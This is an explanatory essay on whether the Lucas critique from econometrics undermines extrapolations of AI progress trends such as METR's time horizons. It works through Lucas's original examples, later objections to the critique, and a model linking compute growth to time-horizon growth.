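# The Lucas critique and AI trend extrapolation: how changes of regime can break a fitted trend

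## AI trend lines and the economists' warning about them

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements, usually a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and extending it forward. Much of what people expect from artificial intelligence over the next few years is based on it. Economists have a standing objection to this practice, the Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. It holds that a relationship estimated under one policy can change when the policy changes, because the people whose behavior produced it adapt. Lucas was writing about subjects such as inflation and unemployment. AI trends also result from the behavior of people, including chip makers, investors, governments and a handful of developers, but how much of his objection applies to AI is an open question.

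The most-watched AI trend line comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tracks the time horizon of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a METR researcher extended the line well past the data, "irresponsibly," to use the post's own word. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, as it has since 2024, it will reach one work-month (167 hours) of software engineering by the end of 2027. If it doubles every seven months, the rate since 2019, it will get there by the end of 2029. The researcher describes a work-month as roughly a new hire's first project.

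That chart plots only task length against date, but the trend it shows also depended on companies buying more chips each year, investors paying for them, no law stopping the training runs, and developers choosing to train their models for software work. Anyone who extends the line to 2027 assumes that all of this will continue at about the same rate, or that any changes will offset each other. The researcher advised against extending it much past tasks that take a work-month, because AI systems may by then be speeding up AI research, and because limits on computing power may slow progress around 2030.

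*METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's 2026 revision of its estimates, puts the growth of time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. If that is right, much of the recent growth comes from a one-time shift in how developers spend their budgets.

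### Reading a line on a log chart

An exponential trend multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. On an ordinary chart it curves upward more and more steeply. A logarithmic chart, or log plot, spaces its vertical scale by ratios, so that the distance from 1 hour to 2 hours equals the distance from 8 to 16, and an exponential trend becomes a straight line. The doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate, is the slope of that line in another form. If a horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months

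$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}, \qquad \log_2 H(t) = \log_2 H_0 + \frac{t}{d}.$$

The yearly growth factor is $2^{12/d}$, which comes to about 3.3 for a seven-month doubling time and 8 for a four-month one.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Reaching a work-month, or 167 hours, would take $\log_2(167/12)$, or about 3.8, doublings. That is 15 months at the fast rate and 27 at the slow one, so models would reach a work-month in May 2027 or in the spring of 2028.

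The starting point is nearly as uncertain as the slope. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out that METR's confidence interval for that model, the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 5 hours to 66. The fast line reaches a work-month in October 2027 if it starts at 5 hours, but it would already have done so in July 2026 if it started at 66.

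A forecast can therefore miss badly without any change in the world's rules. Cotra (2026) describes her own such miss in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December, and she raised her median guess to 24 because the recent pace looked faster. Opus 4.6 was then estimated at 12 hours, only two and a half months after its predecessor's release. She called her forecast much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. A steeper recent slope and a noisy measurement are enough to explain the miss, without a new law or a crash.

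The data points also don't determine which curve to draw. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits METR's data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential early on, passes through a nearly straight middle and then flattens. The fit is in-sample, meaning it was judged on the same points used to draw it, and the paper acknowledges that a plateau is not certain. By November 2026 the flattening had not appeared, at least on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes some capabilities as still on an exponential path.

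### What the main series measure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are calculated. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in its collection. It then fits a logistic curve for each AI system, relating the chance of success to the logarithm of that human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. It measures difficulty, so a system with a 12-hour horizon may take far less than 12 hours to finish a task that would take an expert 12 hours.

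The evidence is weakest for long tasks. METR's January 2026 collection (METR, 2026) had 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analyzed the 228 tasks with 26 AI systems and a more flexible curve, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

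The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The 12-hour figure therefore comes from an older model and an older set of tasks.

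Figures from real work are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. A curve through the two October figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that extrapolated horizon charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research. The tasks and the scoring differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is a good reason to ask what kind of work is meant when someone quotes a date for the work-month.

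Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, wrote that the largest training runs passed $10^{24}$ FLOP around early 2023. He expected the field's cumulative computation to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which works out to a three- to fourfold increase each year. Most leading developers no longer publish the training compute of their newest models, so recent values are outside estimates.

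Benchmarks, the field's standard tests, stop being informative once models approach full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many of them on one scale so that forecasters can compare models across years. The scale has no natural unit, and people track progress on it in points per year.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on Anthropic's own capability measure, the scores of the company's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as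 METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is right, a trend of capability against compute fitted before October 2025 would have underpredicted later scores.

The price of a fixed capability is what a buyer pays for a stated level of performance, such as the cost of running the cheapest model that passes a given test. Each level of performance has its own price history, so no single number describes them all. This price also differs from spending, which can rise while the price of any given task falls. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI agents, valued at list prices, reached $2,400 in October 2026, up 62% in a month.

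A related trend is in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also places models on a common capability scale, fits a line to at least three models within a narrow band of the scale to estimate how much less compute later models needed to get there. It also estimates how much capability rose each year at a fixed compute budget. Those estimates ranged sixteenfold, from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median around 0.4.

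### Fort Knox and its guards

Fort Knox, in Kentucky, holds a large part of the US government's gold, and nobody has ever robbed it. An analyst who wants to know whether the guards are worth their wages might run a regression, a statistical fit of how one quantity moves with another, of yearly robberies on the number of guards. There were no robberies in any year, whether there were many guards or somewhat fewer, so she would estimate that guards have no effect and advise dismissing them all.

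Her arithmetic is correct and her advice is terrible, because thieves make decisions too. Suppose a thief tries his luck only if

$$p(g)\,V > C,$$

where $p(g)$ is his chance of success against $g$ guards, $V$ the value of the gold he could carry off and $C$ what the attempt costs him, prison included. At every staffing level on record, $p(g)V$ was smaller than $C$. The data contain no year in which the inequality went the other way, and dismissing the guards would bring one about.

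Economists call the analyst's finding a reduced-form relationship, meaning a statistical pattern between observed quantities that does not separate the causes and decisions behind it. The inequality is a very small structural model. Its parts stand for separate causes, so an analyst can change the guards while holding the thief's greed and fear of prison fixed. A regime is a lasting set of rules, prices and expectations under which the people who produce the data make their decisions. For example, a guarded fort and an unguarded fort are different regimes.

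The reduced-form pattern forecasts well as long as the regime lasts. With the guards in place, a prediction of no robberies next year will very probably be right. Accordingly, Ljungqvist (2018), in the entry *Lucas Critique* in a standard dictionary of economics, describes the critique's target as the use of relationships from past data to forecast the effects of a new policy.

METR's line is an extreme case of a reduced-form model, since its only explanatory variable is the date, which doesn't cause anything. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives a rule for forecasting a trend when nothing is known about what drives it. The median guess for how long the trend will keep its present shape is the time since it last changed shape. From late 2026, that rule gives the horizon trend about seven more years if the last change was in 2019, and less than three if it was in 2024. The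 alternative is the structural approach, which is to study what drives the trend, such as how many more data centers companies can build.

### Where the critique could bite

According to the Lucas critique, a relationship in past data partly reflects how people chose to act under the rules and expectations of the time. When those change, people choose differently, so the relationship can fail even if it fitted well before.

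The people who drive AI trends watch the charts. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing over time-horizon scores, and hundreds of billions of dollars being spent on chips and data centers in the hope of keeping the curve rising. Expectations about the trend therefore help cause it.

Four kinds of regime change could disturb the trend: export controls on chips and models, regulation that restricts training or data centers, a collapse of investment, and strategic decisions by developers. Each could produce a structural break, a lasting change in the process that generates a series, such as a new growth rate. An export control may simply slow the growth of a country's training compute. But the country's developers may also respond by finding ways to get more from each chip, which changes the relation between compute and capability. The Lucas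 critique is about this kind of response. A trend can also break because the measure stops recording the same thing. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 were internal and unreleased, so a chart of public models would have left them out.

No standard text applies the Lucas critique to AI trend extrapolation. The title question of Muller's *Can Transformers Escape the Lucas Critique?* is about transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, rather than trends in AI progress. Erdil criticizes naive extrapolation of AI because it anchors forecasters to what systems can already do, so they overlook abilities that have not yet appeared. This differs from Lucas's objection, since it would be a problem even if every rule and budget stayed the same.

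*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), is the closest in spirit to the Lucas critique. Language models drafted it under the researchers' direction. One limit it lists for current methods is that forecasts influence the outcomes they predict. It recommends bringing in econometricians and making conditional forecasts, with a separate trajectory for each investment or policy scenario. The case for applying the Lucas critique to AI therefore has to draw on econometrics, AI forecasting and policy research.

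## Lucas's argument, step by step

In the early 1970s, economists routinely compared policies by running them through large statistical models of the national economy. These models implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation, which contradicted economic theory. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas sided with the theory. He thought the models' short-term forecasts were good and likely to improve, but he argued that even a perfect estimate of how the economy worked before a policy change could mislead economists about what would happen afterward.

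### From fixed parameters to policy rules

The standard model of the time had this form:

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t,\; x_t,\; \theta,\; e_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$ (consumption, investment, prices and so on), $x_t$ stands for policies and other outside influences, and $e_t$ for random shocks. $F$ is the form of the equations. The parameters, $\theta$, are numbers such as the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend, and economists estimate them from past data. To compare two tax policies, they put two sequences of $x$ into the same $F$ with the same $\theta$ and see which outcome they prefer. If $\theta$ is fixed, more data sharpen the estimates, and a model that forecasts the next quarter accurately also reliably predicts the effects of a policy lasting ten years.

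But $\theta$ describes decisions, and people make decisions by looking ahead. How much of a pay rise a household spends depends on whether it expects the extra money to last. Anyone who changes the behavior of $x$ and keeps the old $\theta$ is therefore assuming that people go on expecting the old policy after the government has adopted a new one. Lucas proposed a different pair of equations:

$$x_t = G(y_t,\; \lambda,\; \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F(y_t,\; x_t,\; \theta(\lambda),\; e_t)$$

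Policy now follows a rule, $G$. Its parameters, $\lambda$, might include how sharply the government cuts taxes when output falls, and $\eta_t$ is the part of policy that follows no pattern. The crucial addition is $\theta(\lambda)$, which means that behavior depends on the rule. A new rule therefore changes the economy both directly and through the way people respond to it. Forecasting its effect requires knowing how $\theta$ varies with $\lambda$, but data from a single rule give the value of $\theta$ only for that rule, so the other values have to come from theory.

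Lucas closed the paper with a syllogism. The parameters of an economic model summarize what people do when they make the best decisions they can. The best decision changes when the things people have to forecast change. So any change of policy will systematically change the parameters. The logic is sound if one accepts the premises, but judging how large the change will be requires examples, and the paper gives three.

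### A raise that people know will last

In the simplest example, a household spends a fixed share of its permanent income, which is the steady income that it would value as much as the uneven income it expects. Because it cannot see the future, it estimates its permanent income from past incomes and gives recent years more weight. An economist who regresses spending on current and past incomes will recover those weights and get a good fit.

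Suppose the government then announces a payment of \$1,000 a year to every household, forever. If people believe it, their permanent income rises by \$1,000 at once and their spending rises in proportion. The fitted equation predicts a slower response, because in the old data a jump in income was often temporary. With a discount factor of 0.95 and weights that shrink by 30% for each year into the past (values chosen for illustration), the equation predicts a third of the true increase in spending in the first year and about 84% by the fifth.

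That error fades, but Lucas showed that other errors persist. If the payment grows by 2% a year and households know it, they take the future growth into account from the start, while an average of past incomes always lags behind. With the same illustrative values, the equation's forecast settles at about three-fifths of the true effect.

### The investment tax credit

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how such measures, including an American credit of 1962, affect the demand for equipment. Lucas considered their work the best of its kind, but they treated every tax change as permanent. Governments that use a credit to fight a recession, however, want firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy now rather than later.

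Take a machine that costs 1. With a credit at rate $\psi_t$, the buyer pays $1-\psi_t$. The cost of capital is $r$ a year, and a fraction $\delta$ of the machine wears out each year. The remaining $1-\delta$ is worth what an equivalent new machine will cost next year after that year's credit. Leaving aside the taxes that apply with or without the credit, the machine has to earn at least the following amount during the year to be worth buying:

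$$(1+r)(1-\psi_t) - (1-\delta)(1-E_t\psi_{t+1}) = r+\delta - \big[(1+r)\psi_t - (1-\delta)E_t\psi_{t+1}\big]$$

Here $E_t\psi_{t+1}$ is the credit firms expect next year. The bracketed term is the amount by which the credit lowers the hurdle, and in the model firms' desired stock of equipment rises in proportion to that amount. The expected credit enters with a minus sign, so a firm has less reason to buy today if it expects the credit to be available next year.

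Now let the credit switch between zero and a fixed rate $\psi$. If it is off this year, it will be on next year with probability $q$. If it is on, it will stay on with probability $p$. Firms know both numbers. The term in brackets is then $(1+r)\psi-(1-\delta)p\psi$ in a year with the credit and $-(1-\delta)q\psi$ in a year without it. Switching the credit on thus lowers the hurdle by the difference:

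$$\psi\,\big[\,1+r+(q-p)(1-\delta)\,\big]$$

Hall and Jorgenson had implicitly assumed that firms never expect a credit but, once it arrives, expect it to stay. That means $q=0$ and $p=1$, and the expression shrinks to $\psi(r+\delta)$. At the other extreme the credit comes often and never lasts, so that $q=1$ and $p=0$, and the expression becomes $\psi(2+r-\delta)$. The ratio of the two effects is

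$$\frac{2+r-\delta}{r+\delta}.$$

With Hall and Jorgenson's own values of $r=0.14$ and $\delta=0.15$, the ratio is about 7. A more realistic credit, which is off for five years on average and then on for one ($q=1/5$ and $p=0$), has about 4.5 times the effect of the permanent credit.

The table works this out for a 10% credit on a machine that costs \$100.

| What firms expect | Hurdle falls while the credit is on | Hurdle rises while it is off | Total swing | Ratio to permanent |
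|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, then a permanent one | \$2.90 | \$0 | \$2.90 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | \$11.40 | \$1.70 | \$13.10 | 4.5 |
| On and off in alternate years | \$11.40 | \$8.50 | \$19.90 | 6.9 |

The temporary credit has a larger effect because the buyer keeps the discount. Under a permanent credit, a firm pays \$90 for the machine, but new machines will also cost \$90 next year, which lowers the value of its used one. The firm therefore saves only a year's interest and wear on \$10, or \$2.90. If the credit lapses by next year, the firm has paid \$90 for a machine that it will then own when new ones cost \$100, so its used machine is worth more. In years without the credit, firms that expect it back soon have a reason to wait, which further widens the gap in investment between years with and without it.

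Lucas offered these ratios as orders of magnitude. They assume that firms reach the stock of equipment they want within a year, and he expected a more realistic delay to reduce them somewhat. They also compare years with and without the credit under a policy that firms already understand, so they don't measure the effect of introducing that policy. For the 1962 credit itself, he thought an accurate estimate might be impossible, because the credit was new and nobody could say what rule firms believed the government was following. Anyone forecasting the response to the first law of its kind has the same problem.

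### The Phillips curve

The third example, the Phillips curve, was the one that mattered politically. The curve is a pattern in historical data in which unemployment is low when inflation is high. Many economists had taken it to mean that a government could choose lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

In Lucas's version, sellers in many separate markets each see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When a seller's price rises, she can't tell whether her product has become more valuable or whether all prices are going up. She guesses that it is some of each and produces a little more. Across the economy, output therefore rises above its normal level, $\bar y_t$, when inflation is higher than people expected. If inflation varies randomly around an average of $\pi$, and people know that average, then

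$$y_t - \bar y_t = c\,(\text{inflation}_t - \pi).$$

As long as $\pi$ stays the same, an economist who plots output against inflation finds a stable upward-sloping line. If $c$ is 0.5 and $\pi$ is 2%, output is 1% above normal in years when inflation happens to be 4%. The government concludes that it can keep output 1% above normal by holding inflation at 4%. But once people expect 4% inflation, $\pi$ is also 4%, the difference in the brackets is zero on average, and the extra output disappears. The economist could not have detected this problem from the old data. Adding past inflation rates to the regression, a natural check, would not have improved the fit.

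The slope $c$ also depends on policy. The more of a price rise sellers attribute to their own market, the more they respond to it. If general inflation and changes in relative prices have the same variance, sellers attribute half of the rise to their own market. If a more erratic policy triples the variance of general inflation, they attribute only a quarter, which halves $c$.

Glasner (2013), in *The Lucas Critique Revisited*, objects that the example is too narrow to support a general conclusion. It includes only one good and one kind of mistake, so it leaves out every other way an economy can go wrong. This objection fairly limits what the example proves about inflation, but one example is enough to show that a well-fitting relationship can disappear when someone tries to use it.

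Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, raises a different objection, that this kind of story needs economists who refuse to learn. Once the government raised inflation, anyone who tried past inflation rates as predictors would soon find from the new data that output depends on the gap between current inflation and its recent average. The forecaster would be wrong for a while and then correct herself. This is more reassuring the faster the data arrive and the less people stake on the forecast in the meantime.

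In the United States the menu failed in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment both rose. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, show that many builders of the older models accepted that policy could change behavior but doubted that this explained what happened that decade, and generally looked for other causes.

### What Lucas conceded

Lucas wrote that for short-term forecasting his conclusion was of "only occasional significance." He noticed that working forecasters did not really treat $\theta$ as fixed, and he thought they were right not to. They ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and shifted an equation up or down when its recent errors all had the same sign.

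To describe this practice he used adaptive regression, a method of the economists Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott. It lets the parameters drift:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \xi_{t+1}$$

Each $\xi$ is a small random step. The best forecast then gives recent observations the most weight and old ones very little. Cooley and Prescott had found that this kind of forecast performed well over short periods, even against fairly sophisticated fixed-parameter models.

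Long forecasts are less reliable because the parameter's steps add up. If each step has variance $s^2$, the parameter's variance after $n$ periods is $ns^2$, which grows without limit. The error grows even faster for a trend line whose slope drifts in this way, because each change in slope keeps moving the line in all later periods. With monthly steps, the drift alone makes the error of a four-year forecast nearly eight times as large as that of a one-year forecast. People who extrapolate METR's time horizons from the doubling time since 2024, rather than since 2019, are doing informal adaptive regression. This is a sensible way to forecast next year, but its success next year will be only weak evidence about 2030.

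Lucas also pointed out that not all drift comes from people adapting to policy. He gave the example of technological change, which he said a random walk probably describes well. This qualification matters for AI because technology drives much of the trend, so some changes in the trend will be ordinary drift, not caused by a change of regime.

Some policies make even short-term forecasts wrong. When a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households have less to spend but know the loss won't last, so they keep spending much as before. The share of after-tax income they spend jumps immediately, and an equation that uses the old share is wrong from the first quarter.

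Finally, he thought people's responses could be predictable when the government announces a rule and they understand it. In the tax credit example, anyone who knows $p$ and $q$ can work out what firms will do. If a government makes a series of unexplained decisions, people will discover the new policy only gradually, perhaps seeing it at first as extra noise, and an outsider is unlikely to be able to forecast how they will adjust. Lucas concluded that policymakers have to explain their policy to citizens if they want to predict how citizens will respond.

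### Earlier versions of the argument

Lucas claimed little originality. He credited Frank Knight, who wrote on risk and uncertainty in 1921, with the idea that people's responses become predictable only when they and the forecaster share a view of what is coming. He credited the modern form of this idea to John Muth, who introduced rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts match the true probabilities. Lucas used this assumption to calculate his examples, but as Sims notes, it is stronger than the critique needs. Expectations only have to respond to policy in some way.

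Lucas also wrote that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms, naming Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen. This was generous to Tinbergen, since the framework Lucas was attacking was also Tinbergen's. Waldmann (2015) writes in *Lucas Critique upside down* that some economists call the argument the Marschak critique.

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo had used a car to explain the central idea in 1944. Recording the car's top speed at each position of the accelerator pedal on a flat, dry road gives a relationship accurate enough to use for driving, but it may fail if part of the engine changes. Haavelmo said such a relationship had little autonomy, a term he took from his fellow Norwegian Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction have much more autonomy because they describe one part of the mechanism regardless of what the other parts are doing.

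Haavelmo also warned about quantities that move smoothly over time. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and time horizons grow eightfold. Because $8 = 4^{1.5}$, a chart will show horizons rising as the 1.5th power of compute, with an excellent fit. But the exponent only compares two growth rates. If a chip shortage cut compute growth to twofold, the formula would give horizon growth of 2.8-fold ($2^{1.5}$). Horizons could still grow eightfold if something else that happened to grow alongside compute, such as the number of researchers, had been driving them. As long as both series stay on their old paths, we cannot tell from the chart whether compute or something else is driving horizons.

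### Does it matter to people who only forecast?

Lucas was addressing people who advise governments. Most people who extrapolate AI trends have no say over export controls or interest rates and only want to know what will happen. Waldmann reports that supporters of the critique often exempt such forecasters, on the grounds that nothing they do can change the parameters. He doesn't fully accept the exemption, since a forecaster with little data also has to make strong assumptions about behavior.

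A more direct reply is that the parameters respond to government policy regardless of who is forecasting. An analyst at a machine-tool company might predict orders from data gathered under a permanent tax credit. If the legislature then makes the credit temporary, her forecast will fail, even though she had no part in the decision. Her method had been safe because the policy stayed the same. Policy usually does stay the same over a few quarters, but that is much less safe to assume over five years.

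A forecast can also fail after a policy change even if no one's behavior has adapted. *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* attributes forecast failure to large, unexpected shifts in the deterministic parts of a series, such as its average level or growth rate, and not to the Lucas critique. If the government doubles the credit and firms respond to each dollar as before, the analyst can put the new number into her old equation. She needs a new equation if firms respond differently to each dollar. A line fitted only to dates will fail in both cases, without showing which of them occurred.

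Sims doubts that true changes of regime happen often enough to worry about. He calls the critique "a cautionary footnote" to ordinary policy analysis. Permanent changes are rare by definition, he argues, and most policy swings back and forth as governments come and go. The public knows this, and a long enough record will include its responses to both sides. A reduced-form model fitted to that record can then forecast well even if nobody has worked out how expectations form. For example, an economist can predict the effect of a tax on peanuts if peanut taxes have varied before for unrelated reasons. If nobody has ever taxed peanuts, the economist must rely on assumptions about supply and demand.

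He sees the critique as a special case of the familiar warning against applying a model to conditions far outside its data. The critique adds that a policy can look ordinary and still be unprecedented. Suppose a quantity normally goes up or down by 3% a quarter at random. One rise of 3% is routine, but twelve in a row are not, and people will start to expect a thirteenth. The argument is reassuring where the record is long and varied, but METR's series goes back only to 2019, so few policies could have come and gone in that time.

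### When people see the change coming

*Econometric Policy Evaluation: Note* (Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon, 1984) turns the critique against its own simplest version, in which people believe the current regime will last until a new one arrives without warning. *Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Doubly Stochastic Models*, by Carrasco and Gregoir, summarizes the objection: if regimes can change and people are rational, they will attach probabilities to the possible changes and act on them beforehand. Behavior under the old regime then already includes a response to the possible new one. Lucas's tax credit example works this way, since his firms know the odds that the credit will be introduced and withdrawn.

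Thomas Sargent, Lucas's collaborator, admitted the inconsistency. According to Grossman (1984), in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Sargent defended the simpler method by arguing that the fuller one would undermine policy advice, since there is nothing to advise governments about if a known process already determines which policies they choose. That defense doesn't help a forecaster, who isn't giving advice.

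Grossman distinguishes between how things would be if a different policy had always been in force and what will happen if the policy changes now. His example is the number of students who train as engineers, which falls when the course becomes more expensive but rises when people expect it to cost more later. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra \$1,000 in today's cost deters 10,000 students, and that an extra \$1,000 in next year's expected cost leads 6,000 to start early. If the course had always cost \$1,000 more, there would be 4,000 fewer engineers. But if cost increases usually shrink by half within a year, students who see a \$1,000 increase today expect only \$500 of it to remain next year. Only 3,000 then start early, and the number of engineers falls by 7,000. A forecaster with a record of past increases could get the 7,000 figure from a regression, without knowing anything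 about students' preferences.

In the tax credit model, expecting the credit makes the break larger. Mason's *The Lucas Critique: A Critique* takes the point about anticipation further than this model supports, arguing that if the analyst knows a shock is possible, the people in the model must know it too, and can hedge against it so completely that nothing happens when it comes. Suppose firms see a 5% chance each year of a permanent credit. Before it arrives, they hold back a little, and the hurdle for a \$100 machine is 43 cents higher than it would otherwise be. When the credit comes, the hurdle falls by \$3.33, compared with \$2.90 for a complete surprise. The break is therefore about 15% larger, and the data from before the credit are distorted too. Anticipation can also distort earlier data in the other direction. Companies that expect a ban on chip sales have a reason to stock up first,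 which would make the trend in purchases look steepest just before it broke.

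## What an AI trend line is made of

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) replace the date with compute to find out how a compute slowdown would affect METR's trend. They conclude from two equations and two facts about the past that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so if compute grows half as fast, horizons do too. The model is simple, but some of its parts are decisions that people could make differently.

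### From compute to time horizons

The model starts with the link between compute and capability:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

$Y$ is the 50% time horizon in minutes, $C$ is training compute in FLOP, and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. When $A$ doubles, a developer needs half as much training compute for the same result. The product $AC$ is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as additional compute. The function $F$ converts effective compute into a time horizon.

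The other equation describes how algorithms improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}, \qquad \beta, \lambda > 0$$

The left side is the speed at which $A$ rises over time $t$, and $\propto$ means "is proportional to." $E$ is experimental compute, which developers use to try out ideas. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how strongly progress responds to more experiments, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995 to describe research in general.

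Write $g_Y$ for the growth rate of $Y$, and likewise for the other quantities. Suppose that a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by $\gamma$ percent. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A).$$

To find $g_A$, divide the second equation by $A$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. More experiments make algorithms improve faster, but better algorithms make the next improvement harder. The two effects balance when $\beta g_A = \lambda g_E$, which gives

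$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E.$$

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any gap from this balance closes within months, because compute has been growing so fast. Finally, suppose developers always divide their research and development (R&D) compute between training and experiments in the same proportion. Then $C$, $E$ and the total, $R$, all grow at the same rate, and

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_R.$$

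Horizon growth is proportional to compute growth as long as $\gamma$ stays the same while models get bigger. The argument that $\gamma$ stays the same is based on past growth rates. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's tax filings and data from Epoch AI to reconstruct the company's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, and found that it grew at a roughly constant rate. METR's time horizons had also grown at a constant rate. If both growth rates were constant, so was their ratio, and a forecaster only has to multiply that ratio by the expected growth of compute to predict horizon growth.

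They estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute, with the same algorithms, gives about 2.8 times the horizon. Ho and Whitfill put $\lambda/\beta$ at about 0.95 for OpenAI, though they warn that this whole line of research rests on shaky data. Together, these estimates imply that horizons grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute. Roughly half of that growth comes from larger training runs, and the other half from the better algorithms that more experiments produce. The implied rate is close to the historical one, since OpenAI's compute and horizons rose at nearly the same rate.

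### Llama, Qwen and the shape of the curve

Outsiders can test the direct half, the effect of compute when algorithms stay the same, using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each is a family of models in several sizes, which the developer trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. If $\gamma$ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give straight lines with the same slope for both families.

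Whitfill and colleagues collected 30 data points. They inferred Qwen's horizons from its scores on other benchmarks and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted a single slope to all the points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for those levels ($R^2 = 0.906$). An $R^2$ of 1 would mean perfectly straight lines with identical slopes.

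The largest models fell a little below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's compute with the amount a well-proportioned training run would have needed to match its training performance. That raised the $R^2$ to 0.949, but the trend still bent slightly at the top. A curve that flattens as compute grows fits a little better, with an $R^2$ of 0.972.

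Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, since it covers only two families. The test also holds algorithms fixed by design, so it provides no evidence about how researchers turn experiments into better algorithms. That half of the model depends on Jones's equation and the assumption that the equation describes AI developers.

Nobody has yet explained why $F$ should have this shape. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) treats a long task as a chain of steps, all of which the system has to get right. If every step has the same small chance of failure, halving that chance doubles the number of steps a system can complete with either 50% or 80% success. The 50% and 80% horizons would then grow at the same rate, as they do in METR's data. Ududec had considered these equal growth rates a puzzle. His fuller version, in which success at one step depends on the steps before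 it, accounts for similarities between models that METR's curve misses, but not for similar patterns between tasks.

### What a slowdown would do

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, reported by the news site The Information. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at the same rate as in the last projected year. On this path, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The model predicts that AI systems will complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

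The 80% milestone slips further because systems start further away from it, so more of the remaining doublings fall in the slow period. If each doubling takes seven months longer after the slowdown, a milestone two doublings away when the slowdown begins slips by 14 months, and one six doublings away slips by 42 months. In the plain extrapolation, according to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, going from 50% to 80% delays the work-month date by only a few months at the recent pace and about a year at the long-run pace.

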